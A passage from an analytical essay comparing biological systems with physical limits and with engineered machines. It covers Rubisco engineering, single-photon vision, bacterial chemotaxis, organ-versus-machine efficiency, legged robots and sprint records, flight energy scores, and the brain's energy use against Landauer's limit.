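Engineers have made larger gains by changing the processes around Rubisco. South and colleagues (2019) used genes from pumpkin and green algae to give tobacco a shorter route for recycling the faulty product, a change much like the one in the faster-growing poplars that ChristianKl cited. In field trials, several lines produced over 40% more biomass. Leaves also shed excess light as heat, and they continue for minutes after a cloud or another leaf has shaded them, which wastes light they could use. De Souza and colleagues (2022) engineered soybeans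 to stop sooner. These yielded up to 33% more seed in one season, but the next season's trial was disrupted by bad weather and found no significant gain.

Such results show that ordinary crop plants fall short of the practical limit for growth on a farm. They also fit the idea of a fitness valley, because the new recycling route needs several genes at once, some from other species, which a wild plant could hardly acquire one by one.

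No field trial has followed the plants over generations of competition, so it is not known whether the gains would survive in the wild. Farmers supply water and fertiliser and remove weeds, so light and carbon dioxide limit a crop's growth more than they limit a wild plant's. A wild plant short of nitrogen may be unable to use extra sugar, and fast growth can attract grazing animals or leave the plant fewer resources for defence. Garcia-Molina and Leister (2020) found that a similar change to light-shedding made thale cress, a small weed, grow less. The new recycling route may have better prospects in the wild, since it saves energy whenever photorespiration is high.

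### Single photons

Much of the eye's reputation for perfection comes from its sensitivity in the dark. Light comes in photons, and no detector can respond to less than one. In the 1940s, Hecht and colleagues found that people whose eyes had adapted to the dark could report flashes of about five to seven photons. The photons were spread over several hundred rods, the receptor cells for dim light, so two would rarely have hit the same rod. A rod must therefore be able to respond to a single photon, and recordings from toad rods confirmed this about forty years later.

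Whether a person can notice a single photon is less certain. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, tested three men in a dark chamber. Each trial had two brief intervals, and the subject had to say which one contained the light. In the 2,420 trials known to involve exactly one photon, the men were right 51.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Guessing would produce a score that good in about one of every eighteen repeats of the experiment. When the men were most confident, they were right 60% of the time, a result that guessing would be much less likely to produce.

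Scores had to be near 50% because only about 6% of the photons produced a signal in the retina. Someone who noticed every signal and guessed the rest of the time would be right in 53% of trials. The men achieved about half of that three-point advantage over guessing, with a standard error of one percentage point. They also scored 50.5% in trials that almost never contained a photon, so their true advantage may have been smaller.

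*Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* concludes the opposite, that retinal processing keeps single photons from being perceived. In return, the retina encodes contrast more faithfully, which is probably more useful to an animal than detecting single photons.

This dispute does not affect the claim about rods, which do reach the limit of one photon. The eye as a whole is further from its limit. If its job is to register every arriving photon, a 6% success rate falls short by a factor of about 17, though some of the losses occurred in the apparatus. Superconducting detectors register more than 90% of photons, but they work only within a few degrees of absolute zero. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* reports that people and many animals see remarkably close to the limits set by photon statistics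 and the rods' own noise. That is a practical limit, since it takes the rods' noise as given. Cannell was right that eyes can respond to single photons, but this shows only that one component reaches its limit at one task.

### Bacteria that ignore most of what reaches them

*E. coli* finds food by *chemotaxis*, movement along a chemical gradient. The bacterium swims straight for about a second, tumbles, and swims off in a random direction. When the concentration of an attractant is rising, the bacterium tumbles later, so it travels further up the gradient than down it.

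An E. coli cell judges whether the concentration of a chemical is rising from molecules that hit its receptors at random. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, put the arrival rate at about 120,000 molecules per second when the concentration is one micromolar. A random count of N molecules typically varies by the square root of N, so a one-second count is typically off by about 0.3%. If the concentration rises by 10% per millimetre, a cell that moves 14 micrometres up the gradient in one run encounters a rise of only 0.14%, which is smaller than the error in the count.

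In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell showed that this randomness limits the accuracy of any chemical sensor. They assumed that a bacterium has to detect the change in concentration within a single run, and calculated the shortest run that would allow this. Real runs were only slightly longer, so they concluded that chemotaxis was nearly optimal, and most of the field agreed for almost fifty years.

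Mattingly and colleagues tested this in single bacteria. They held the cells in place, raised and lowered the concentration of an attractant in small steps, and used fluorescent proteins to follow the activity of an enzyme that relays the receptors' signal. They also tracked free-swimming cells. From these measurements they calculated how much information about the current rise or fall in concentration an ideal cell could get from the arriving molecules, and how much of that information the enzyme's activity contained.

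In very shallow gradients, the enzyme's activity contained at most about 1.4% of the available information, and less when the background concentration was much higher or lower than one micromolar. The share rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient studied, mainly because even an ideal cell can gain little more information there. The best-placed 5% of cells may come about five times closer to the limit than a typical cell, but they still fall well short of it.

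A cell loses proportionally less speed than information, because its climbing speed varies with the square root of the information. A cell with 1% of the information should climb at a tenth of the ideal speed, and one with 10% at about a third. Simulations agreed well with this rule. Mattingly and colleagues had earlier found that *E. coli* climbs nearly as fast as its information permits, so the shortfall arises in sensing, not in how the cell uses what it senses.

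On this account, Berg and Purcell were wrong to require a correct judgement in each run, because a slight bias is enough when it adds up over many runs. Simulated bacteria climbed a gradient with a signal-to-noise ratio about 35 times below Berg and Purcell's minimum. A later claim, that the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* comes within a factor of about six of the limit, may have a similar problem. The claim relies on the assumption that the cell starts a fresh estimate every tenth of a second. An ideal cell could average over 0.45 seconds, which by Mattingly's calculation puts *V. ordalii* about 90 times further from the limit.

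Nobody knows why *E. coli* wastes so much. It must handle a huge range of concentrations and many different attractants, and amplifying a weak signal may add noise or use energy. Laboratory strains have also been selected for generations in steep gradients, where a poor sensor is good enough. If an individual cell or a mutant turned out to be close to the limit, energy use or competing demands would be the more likely explanation, because the parts would evidently be capable of more.

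Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, doubts that *E. coli* is a poor navigator. Noise in its sensing makes some runs too long and others too short, but in shallow gradients these errors cancel out on average. The slime mould *Dictyostelium*, by contrast, picks a direction by comparing concentrations across its body, so noise sends it the wrong way and its performance depends directly on signal quality. Endres's *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026) adds that very different noise levels changed the results of earlier chemotaxis experiments by only a few percent.

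This explains well how a noisy bacterium makes progress, but it leaves open whether a less noisy one would be faster. Endres's formula takes the strength of the cell's reaction as given, and a cell with a cleaner signal could safely react more strongly. In the simulations, ideal cells climbed much faster. How much fitness the extra speed would bring is unknown, and it may be very little.

### Organs against machines

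Limits like these are hard to calculate for a kidney or a heart, so the usual comparison is with machines. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, made the best-known comparison in an informal document that is unsigned and undated. A caption on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduced in Scene Wiki's *Paul Christiano*, attributes it to him. He probably wrote it between 2018 and 2020, since it links to a news article from August 2018 and Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) describes how Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on future AI used comparisons of this kind.

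Christiano compared how much energy or mass organs and machines need to achieve the same performance. For manufacturing, he converted a machine's price into energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour and compared this with the energy content of the organ's tissue. He concluded that machines are typically two to three orders of magnitude less efficient than organs, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further two to four orders of magnitude. The table below reproduces his, except for two entries for a computer chip.

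| Machine | Measure | Result in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy cost | 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy cost | 1–2 worse |
| Solar power | Efficiency | 1 better |
| Solar power | Payback period | 4 worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Payback period | 2 worse |
| Photodetector | Performance for a given power | 3–4 worse |
| Locomotion | Energy cost | 2 worse |

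The kidney estimate shows how rough the method is. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which averages up to about 170 watts. Christiano estimated that the body uses 80 watts and that the kidneys make up about 0.5% of its mass, and guessed that they use half a watt. The machine would then use 340 times as much power as the kidneys, a difference of about 2.5 orders of magnitude, which is rounded up to 3 in the table.

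But kidneys work much harder than most tissue. Physiologists estimate that they use roughly 8% of the body's resting energy, which would be 6 or 7 watts. With that correction, the machine uses only about 26 times as much energy as the kidneys, or 1.4 orders of magnitude more. However, ten hours of dialysis a week cleans the blood less thoroughly than healthy kidneys do, and the machine makes none of their hormones.

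For manufacturing, Christiano assumed that a $15,000 machine serves 15 patients, or $1,000 per patient, which he converted to 20,000 kilowatt-hours. A 150-gram kidney contains about 225 kilocalories, roughly a quarter of a kilowatt-hour. The gap is about five orders of magnitude, which he reduced to four because much of the price pays for patents and licences. Price is a poor measure of energy because it also covers wages, research and profit.

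Other entries are no more reliable. Christiano's figure of 40 grams for ten square metres of rice leaves should be at least 200 grams by his own numbers. He compared the eye with a camera from 2003 on power, speed and precision, multiplied the three gaps together, and then reduced the result because the eye is not at its best on all three at once. The locomotion entry has no worked calculation behind it, only a list of things he would have liked to examine and a few raw figures for a drone, an insect and two kinds of arm.

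Christiano chose the measures himself, and his entries run from one order of magnitude better to four worse, although he called the gap "surprisingly consistent". The document still makes it hard to believe that evolved designs are generally worse than human ones, but it doesn't show how good an organ could be.

### Which cases get studied

Writers who think that life reaches physical limits tend to cite the same few examples. An article from the American Physical Society (APS) lists rod cells that count photons, embryos that read chemical gradients precisely, and the sensitive motor that drives bacterial flagella. Near-perfection may partly explain why researchers studied these systems so closely, or at least why the systems are well known.

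Enzymes show how large this bias can be. On the bell-curve estimate, only about one enzyme in fifty comes close to the limit, but triosephosphate isomerase helped create a widespread belief that evolution had taken enzymes as far as they could go. Bar-Even's collection isn't a random sample either, since biochemists prefer to study enzymes that are useful or easy to purify. The opposite bias also exists, because badly routed nerves such as the giraffe's laryngeal nerve attract more attention than sensibly routed ones.

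Christiano acknowledged that he needed a more representative sample, though he found it hard to say what that would mean. The research group AI Impacts planned a larger sample. Its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 problems that both engineers and evolution have faced, such as jumping, gluing, producing sound and storing energy. For each, the group meant to collect the best natural solution and the best engineered one, with figures for the machines over time.

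The data would show, for example, how long engineers took to go from half of evolution's best performance to double it, and whether the first machine to match an animal was also as efficient as the animal. If the answers were similar across many problems, AI Impacts would expect artificial intelligence to follow the same pattern. The group has published figures for flight, but its page for the general project still lists the work as in progress, with no results.

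Even a finished version would have compared the best animals with the best machines, so it would not have shown how close a typical organ comes to its limit. That would require choosing the organs and the measures before knowing how well they score. Bar-Even's collection of enzymes is the nearest thing to that so far, and most of those enzymes are far from the physical limit.

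## Animal movement compared with robots and aircraft

For running and flying, we can measure how much energy a whole animal and a whole machine each use to cover a given distance. This makes the comparison fairer than one between a kidney and a dialysis machine, which do only roughly the same job.

The usual measure is the *cost of transport*, which is the energy a moving body uses divided by the product of its weight and the distance it covers. Weight here is a force, mass times the acceleration of gravity, so the units cancel. A 10-kilogram robot weighs 98 newtons. If it uses 20,000 joules to walk a kilometre, its cost of transport is 20,000 / (98 × 1,000), or about 0.2. A lower number is better, and dividing by weight makes it possible to compare bodies of very different sizes, such as a mouse and a lorry.

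### Whole runners

Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024), in *Why animals can outrun robots*, compared animals with legged robots and found that the animals performed much better. They counted walking and jumping as running, and excluded technologies that no autonomous running machine or animal uses to run, such as nuclear reactors and spider silk. They chose representative animals and machines informally. They could not do a meta-analysis, which would average many measurements, because they found no principled way to weight such different organisms and machines.

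Burden's group compared whole animals and robots on range, agility and robustness, and concluded that animals beat robots on all three at every body size. This part of their review has few numbers. In *Why can animals outrun robots?*, Burden explains that the group first planned to score a list of robots and animals on fixed measures. They dropped the plan because existing measures of agility and robustness are poor, and because they didn't want to embarrass their colleagues. Their conclusion about whole animals and robots is therefore an expert judgement supported by examples, and most of the review's measurements are of individual parts.

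Ranger had the longest range of the robots compared, walking 65 km in 31 hours on one battery charge. Its cost of transport was half that of a walking human. This makes it a clear exception to Christiano's table of organs and machines, which puts machine locomotion two orders of magnitude behind that of animals. But its builders designed it for a smooth track, and a small rock could trip it. Its battery made up 23% of its mass, against an average of 9% in four other robots, and a person carries far more energy as fat. Exceptional athletes who eat during the run can cover hundreds of kilometres over several days, some of it on rough ground.

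On agility, some robots came close to the speed of similar-sized animals on regular ground, but the animals were still faster, and their lead grew on uneven or soft ground. The animals also jumped higher and turned more sharply. On robustness, Burden and colleagues mostly give striking examples. A horse's mass grows 20-fold between birth and adulthood, a rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its own weight without tiring, and many insects shed a leg to escape a predator and keep running. Robots lost most of their range and agility when they carried a heavy load or damaged a limb.

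### Comparing the parts

To find the cause, Burden and colleagues divided runners into five subsystems: power, frame, actuators (muscles or motors), sensors and control. The table shows some of the figures behind the comparison, taken from *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, 2024).

| Subsystem | Measure | Animals | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Stored energy, kWh/kg | 6.7 (fat) | 2.7 (petrol), 0.2 (battery) |
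| Power | Delivered power, kW/kg | 1.2 | 0.2 (engine), 10.9 (battery) |
| Frame | Stiffness for its density, MPa·m³/kg | 9.7 (bone) | 71 (carbon fibre) |
| Frame | Strength for its density, kPa·m³/kg | 85 (bone) | 516 (carbon fibre) |
| Actuators | Peak torque, Nm/kg | 6–133 | 14–164 |
| Actuators | Power, W/kg | 50–350 | 1,000–10,000 |
| Sensors | Smallest detectable strain | 10^-5 to 10^-3 | 10^-11 to 10^-8 |
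| Control | Signal delay, as a fraction of the leg's natural swing | 0.004 | 0.000005 |
| Control | Neurons, natural or artificial | 1 million to 86 billion | 10,000 to 1 million |

Animals have a clear advantage in stored energy. About 87% of a fat cell is fuel, and mitochondria turn about 70% of that fuel's energy into ATP. According to the review, fat holds about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as batteries, but the figures in its supplement give a ratio of about 35.

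The figures also measure energy at different stages. The figure for fat is the energy in ATP, before the muscle has moved anything, while the figure for petrol is the engine's mechanical output. Muscle fibres turn only about 30% of their energy into movement, while electric motors can exceed 90%. If the 30% applies to the energy in ATP, a kilogram of fat delivers about 2 kWh of movement and a kilogram of battery about 0.17, so fat's lead over batteries shrinks to about 12 times. According to Burden's supplement, about 13% of petrol's energy reaches a car's wheels, so a kilogram of petrol and tank delivers 1.4 kWh. Fat still delivers the most, but its lead over petrol is much smaller than the table suggests.

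The advantage matters only on long trips without refuelling. A fuel pump delivers energy tens of thousands of times faster than a human gut can absorb it. Slow digestion limits people to about 40 km a day when they run every day for 100 days.

For its density, carbon fibre is about seven times as stiff as bone and six times as strong. Tendon stores more elastic energy per kilogram than carbon fibre, but Kevlar stores two and a half times as much as tendon, and natural rubber about 60 times as much. These measures leave out bone's ability to heal and how well its spongy interior stops cracks.

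The figures for motors need more care because no single motor in the table has both the best torque and the best power. One motor that drives a joint directly produces only 14 newton-metres of torque per kilogram. Gears raise the torque, but they add weight and lower the power per kilogram. A motorised ankle from MIT, weighed without its supporting structure, reaches 164 newton-metres and 329 watts per kilogram. The best human figures in the supplement are 133 newton-metres per kilogram, for the muscles that bend the elbow, and 117 watts per kilogram, for those that straighten the knee. The ankle exceeds these by factors of 1.2 and 2.8, far less than a bare motor's power would suggest. Ordinary motors work badly at insect size, and the crystal actuators that replace them have about the same torque as the weakest cockroach muscles.

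Good light sensors, whether biological or artificial, respond to single photons, and a high-end phone camera has about as many pixels as a human eye has receptors. Artificial strain gauges are far more sensitive than living ones, but animals have many more sensors. Burden and colleagues count 200,000 touch receptors and 50,000 stretch receptors in a human. Their supplement gives a tenth of both numbers, but even these lower counts are far higher than the number of joint sensors in a robot, which is typically fewer than 100.

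Signal delay, as a share of the time a leg takes to swing, is about 900 times greater in nerves than in network cables. Brains have far more neurons than the chips they are compared with, which imitate networks of spiking neurons. But most robots use conventional processors, and Burden knows of no rigorous way to convert transistors into neurons. It is also unclear how many neurons an animal needs to run. One parasitic wasp destroys more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons as it matures, and it can still fly, feed and find hosts.

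### Why better parts did not make a better runner

Burden and colleagues then imagined a cyborg built from the best available parts: fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles, sensors all over the body, fast cables and an enormous neural network. They suspected that engineers still couldn't make it run as well as an animal, even in a simulation where nothing breaks and the controller has perfect information. Because the parts explained so little of animals' advantage, they concluded by elimination that most of it comes from integration, the way the parts work together.

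Burden and colleagues named four obstacles to better integration. Engineers lack good measures of running performance, so they don't know exactly what to optimise. Improving one part can make another worse, as when a stronger motor makes a leg heavier. Parts can also behave in new ways once they are connected, for better or worse, and engineers often find this out only by connecting them. Finally, there are too many combinations to try. Ten design choices with ten options each give ten billion possible robots. They recommended working on small groups of parts, such as a joint with its own motor, spring, sensor and simple controller, and then combining these groups into a robot.

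The argument by elimination depends on the list of measures being complete. Muscle can take almost any shape, spreads its weight around the body and keeps working when some fibres fail, but torque and power per kilogram don't measure any of these properties. Burden himself thinks the result means that engineers measure the wrong things about parts. The cyborg doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody has built it, even in simulation. Researchers have evolved simpler virtual bodies, but to study other questions.

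Still, the comparison is awkward for both sides of the dispute about evolution. Engineers can match or beat most of an animal's parts, often by a wide margin, which is hard to square with the view that evolved designs are close to the best possible. Cannell would presumably answer that an animal has to grow its bones and can't grow carbon fibre. But by 2024 the better parts had not produced a much better whole, and anyone who expects them to has to explain why. This weakens the premise that better designs are more capable, at least where "better" refers to parts.

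Neither result measures how far an animal is from a physical limit, and that limit is almost useless for travel on level ground. A body moving at constant speed and height needs energy only to overcome friction and air resistance, and in principle moving slowly enough can make both arbitrarily small. The minimum energy needed to travel a given distance is therefore close to zero, and every animal and robot uses far more. A practical limit for legs would be more informative, but Burden and colleagues don't calculate one.

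### Records on prepared courses

The claim that animals are faster than legged robots has quickly become outdated. Tao, Jin and colleagues built BP2, a 36 kg four-legged robot that reached 10.74 metres per second on concrete (*Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics*, 2026). The previous record, set by the robot WildCat, was about 8.8 metres per second. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026), a second paper on BP2, reports a top speed of 11.65 metres per second and a 100-metre time of 11.67 seconds.

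Tao and colleagues compare robots with 171 species of mammal, whose top speeds roughly follow

v = 25.5 m^0.26 (1 − e^(−22 m^(−0.6))),

where v is in kilometres per hour and m is body mass in kilograms. For 36 kg this gives about 60 kilometres per hour, or 16.6 metres per second. BP2's best outdoor speed is therefore about 70% of what is typical for a mammal of its weight, and the fastest mammals do much better than the typical one.

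BP2's speed is relevant to the argument about integration because BP2 was 65% faster than HOUND, the previous record holder among electric four-legged robots, with almost the same peak motor power. HOUND ran at 6.5 metres per second with motors that peaked at about 1,706 watts, while the motors in BP2's hind legs peaked at 1,765 watts.

Tao and colleagues attribute this to the way its legs push on each other through the trunk. They took the idea from the 17th-century scientist Christiaan Huygens, who noticed that two pendulum clocks on a shared beam fell into step. Robot designers usually make legs as light as possible, because light legs are easier to control. But a heavy swinging leg also moves the trunk, and the trunk's movement can help reverse the swing of the other legs. In a model of BP2 running at 10 metres per second, the thigh needs about 250 newton-metres of torque to reverse its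 swing at one point in the stride. The motor can supply at most 100, and forces from the rest of the moving body help make up the difference. Tao and colleagues chose the hardware and the gait together to exploit this effect.

BP2 therefore supports the view that integration was holding robots back, but suggests that engineers can improve it quickly. The robot still has weaknesses. Over the first five metres it accelerated half as fast as a trained sprinter and lost nearly a second. On a treadmill it stayed above 10 metres per second for 86 seconds, while its hottest joint warmed by about 1.8 °C every second. The analysis covers only running in a straight line.

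Two-legged robots have improved even faster. The best 100-metre time at the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing was 21.50 seconds, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026). In August 2026 a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran the distance in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Robots at the same games also beat the men's records for 400 metres, 1,500 metres and the high jump, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?*.

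Bolt is slow by the standards of mammals. The formula gives 17.5 metres per second for a 70-kilogram animal, while Tiangong Ultra averaged 11.6 from start to finish and Bolt 10.4. The robot also had trouble stopping. ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that the champion and several others crashed into a padded barrier beyond the finish line. Staff sprayed some of them with fire extinguishers, and almost all the robots left on stretchers. In ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026), Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the sprint a significant milestone but thought it more important whether robots could stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

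Robots have also beaten people over a longer distance. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) reports that a robot from the phone maker Honor finished the 2026 race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds without remote control. The human record is about 57 minutes, and the winning robot of 2025 took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A remote-controlled Honor robot was two minutes faster, but the scoring favoured autonomous robots. About 60% of the entrants were remote-controlled.

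The rules also allowed teams to pick up fallen robots. The winner crashed near the finish, and people had to put it back on its feet, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026). The result is impressive evidence of speed and endurance on a road, but much weaker evidence of robustness, because the robots could get help. Even so, only 6 of 21 robots had finished the year before.

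### Rough ground

Robots are much slower away from tracks and roads. In *SSR* (2026), a humanoid covered 1.3 km of stairs, platforms, rough ground and grassy slopes in an industrial park in 40 minutes without a misstep. Its average speed of 0.54 metres per second was less than half of normal human walking speed, while the half-marathon winner averaged about 7 metres per second.

Humanoid robots are still making progress on difficult terrain. *Let Humanoids Hike! Integrative Skill Development on Complex Trails* (2025) tested humanoids on simulated trails and left kilometre-long trails for future work. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) describes a humanoid that crossed several staircases and flat stretches without falling, but its long-duration test lasted only four minutes. The 50-metre course in *RPL* (2026) had a 20-degree slope, stairs, and stepping stones that were 25 cm across with 60 cm gaps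 between them. The robot completed 6 of 10 runs, with a single misstep counted as failure.

Four-legged robots do better. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) reports six months of trials that included forest with exposed roots and fallen logs. But the robot reached its top speed, 4.25 metres per second, on an indoor obstacle course, where it leapt onto a 60 cm step. In *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025), the robot Raibo reached 4 metres per second and crossed a 2.5-metre gap by using the walls as footholds, also on a course its makers had built.

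Hardly any of these trials included an animal or a person on the same course. A table in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) is a partial exception. It lists speeds on rough blocks of 0.079 metres per second for an early version of a humanoid and an estimated 0.7 for a human. Animals very probably still lead on natural ground, and by more than they do on a track, but nobody can say by how much.

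The same contrast appears at insect size. CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why* reports that HAMR-Jr, a robot that fits on a penny, sprints as fast as a cheetah, which presumably means relative to its length. The robot moves less well sideways and over bumps, while a cockroach runs over gravel, climbs walls and squeezes through cracks. Kaushik Jayaram, who helped to design the robot and is one of Burden's co-authors, said that optimising for forward speed can reduce turning ability. Designers can ignore such trade-offs when they build a robot for one record, but a cockroach faces all of them at once. The records therefore show that a machine can beat a human runner at one task, but are weak evidence that it could replace a general-purpose body.

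### Flight, and a score that cannot be right

AI Impacts finished one of its planned comparisons between evolution and engineers, the one on flight. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) scores two animals and nine machines on two measures.

The first measure is distance per unit of energy. The monarch butterfly travelled 3,000 to 20,000 times as far per unit of energy as the best machine, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. Most of this difference comes from the butterfly's low weight, which is well under a gram. If two flyers have the same cost of transport, one with a thousandth of the mass goes a thousand times as far on each joule.

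The second measure, mass times distance divided by energy, removes this effect. It is the reciprocal of g times the cost of transport, so a higher score is better. The wandering albatross scored 1.4 to 3.0 kilogram-metres per joule, about 2 to 8 times the 0.39 to 0.83 of the best aircraft then included, the Boeing 747-400. But a version of AI Impacts (2020) updated in October 2022 added the Airbus Zephyr S, a light solar-powered aircraft. Its score of 111.7 seemed to be almost two orders of magnitude better than the albatross's.

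A short calculation shows that this number can't be a fair measure of the aircraft. In level flight, lift equals weight, which is mass m times g. The *lift-to-drag ratio*, L/D, is how many times larger the lift is than the drag, and it is also how many metres an aircraft can glide in still air for each metre of height it loses. Drag is therefore mg divided by L/D, and flying a distance d takes work equal to drag times d. If only a fraction η of the energy supply ends up as this work, the energy used is mgd / (η × L/D). Rearranging gives

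mass × distance / energy = η × (L/D) / g.

For an excellent electric aircraft with a lift-to-drag ratio of 40 and an efficiency of 80%, the score is 32 / 9.81, or about 3.3. A score of 111.7 would require efficiency times lift-to-drag ratio to be about 1,100. Even with a perfect motor, the Zephyr would have to be able to glide about 1,100 km from a height of 1 km, while the best gliders manage about 70 km.

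The same check works for the 747 and the albatross. The table below assumes a lift-to-drag ratio of 17 and an efficiency of 35% for the 747, and a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 and Burden's muscle efficiency of 30% for the albatross. These values are rough, but the conclusions don't need precise ones.

| Flyer | Score, kg·m/J | η × L/D that the score implies | Plausible η × L/D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 4–8 | 6 |
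| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 14–29 | 6 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | about 1,100 | 32 |

The 747 passes this check. The Zephyr's score is about 34 times too high, so the count must leave out some 97% of the energy the aircraft needs, probably sunlight. AI Impacts says that energy gains from solar power and air currents "were not included in the final score". This could mean that the group removed the benefit of the free energy, or that it never counted the free energy as energy used. Only the second reading would make the score too high. But a solar aircraft uses no fuel, so if only fuel counted, its score would be infinite. The actual score of 111.7 therefore fits neither a count of all the energy nor a count of fuel alone.

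The albatross seems to have a milder form of the same problem. Its score is 2 to 5 times what its wings and muscles should allow. Even with the highest muscle efficiency that Burden and colleagues mention, 63%, its score would be only about 1.3. Albatrosses use *dynamic soaring*, in which they gain energy by moving between slower wind near the waves and faster wind above. Food therefore supplies only part of the energy for their flight, and the wind supplies the rest. If this explains the high score, most or all of the albatross's lead over the 747 in 2020 came from the wind.

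Whether to count the wind's energy depends on the question. Using the wind is a real adaptation for an albatross because it needs less food to survive. But a comparison of wings and muscles should count all the energy, which makes the albatross and the 747 about equal, at roughly 0.6. A well-built electric aircraft would do about five times better than either.

AI Impacts called its comparison weak evidence. The group chose the entries informally, had no data on very small drones, and noted that neither the animals nor the machines were made purely to score well on its measures. In 2020 it also cautiously inferred that much better performance might be hard to reach, because all eleven entries scored within two orders of magnitude of each other on the second measure. The 2022 version no longer contains this argument, presumably because the Zephyr seemed to refute it. The formula is a good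 reason to drop the argument, though the Zephyr's score is not. Under that formula, a glider with a lift-to-drag ratio of 70 and a motor without losses would score about 7, more than ten times the 747's average.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the gap to a practical limit, which the running comparisons could not. An albatross with its own wings but perfect muscles would score about 2 instead of 0.6, so muscle accounts for a factor of about 3. The wings account for the remaining factor of 3.5 between the bird and the ideal glider, partly because small, slow wings produce more drag for their lift. The albatross is therefore about one order of magnitude short of the ideal glider, which nobody has yet built, and perhaps only half an order short of the best flyer with wings like its own.

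## How close the brain is to its limits

We can estimate how far an albatross is from the ideal glider because everyone agrees on what wings are for, but there is no such agreement about brains. Most people who try to measure how far the brain is from its limits therefore treat it as a computer and ask how much energy it uses per operation. Physics sets a minimum energy for one operation, erasing a bit.

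### Twenty watts and the cost of a bit

Erasing a bit means putting a memory that could hold either 0 or 1 into one standard state, whatever it held before. Two possible states become one. Thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so the surroundings have to make up the difference by taking in heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out that this heat is at least

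kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, or 310 kelvin, Landauer's limit is 3.0 × 10^-21 joules. A brain uses about 20 joules a second, which would pay for 6.7 × 10^21 erasures.

Neurons pass signals to each other at synapses. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that the brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses, each handling a signal once every two seconds on average. That makes 10^14 synaptic events a second, and the brain uses enough energy on each one to erase 67 million bits. Cannell also cites an older estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, which works out at about 2 × 10^15 events a second for a 10-watt brain, or enough energy per event to erase 1.7 million bits. Merkle calculated the event rate by dividing the brain's power by the energy a spike needs to travel one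 millimetre, so his estimate isn't an independent check on the energy per event.

These ratios overstate the brain's inefficiency because a synaptic event does more than erase one bit. A synapse stores a connection strength, scales the incoming signal by it, adds the result to the receiving neuron's voltage and sometimes changes its own strength. A digital chip might do part of this by multiplying two 8-bit numbers, which needs at most 16 erasures. Allowing for those erasures would still leave a ratio of about four million on Cannell's count. Some of the brain's 20 watts also goes to keeping cells alive, which a chip doesn't have to do.

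Landauer's limit is better for ruling out high estimates of how much the brain computes than for showing how well it computes. The physicist Jared Kaplan, speaking to Open Philanthropy, compared using it to capping the number of fraudulent votes in an American election at the world's population. He still found such caps useful against people who claim to have no idea how much the brain computes.

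Other physicists seem to disagree about the brain's efficiency. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. He noted that some biological systems use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert argued that an organ that uses so much energy has presumably been under strong selection to save it. As with Steiner and Cannell on fusion, the two views are compatible if Riedel's concerns the physical limit and Wolpert's concerns the practical limit for cells.

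The gap is far larger when measured by what a person does instead of what the synapses do. In *The unbearable slowness of being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. For example, a typist working at 120 words a minute hits about ten keys a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. The senses take in roughly a billion bits a second, and Zheng and Meister regard this difference as unexplained.

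| What is counted | Rate per second | Erasures that 20 watts would buy for each |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events (Cannell) | 10^14 | 7 × 10^7 |
| Bits of behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 7 × 10^20 |

The same brain is eight orders of magnitude from the limit in the first row and almost 21 in the second. The second row leaves out most of what a brain does, such as controlling the exact path of each finger, recognising the keyboard and keeping the typist upright.

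*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes measuring an intelligent system by how many bits it learns about its surroundings per joule and how many bits of control it gains over them per joule. At room temperature, Landauer's limit corresponds to about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule.

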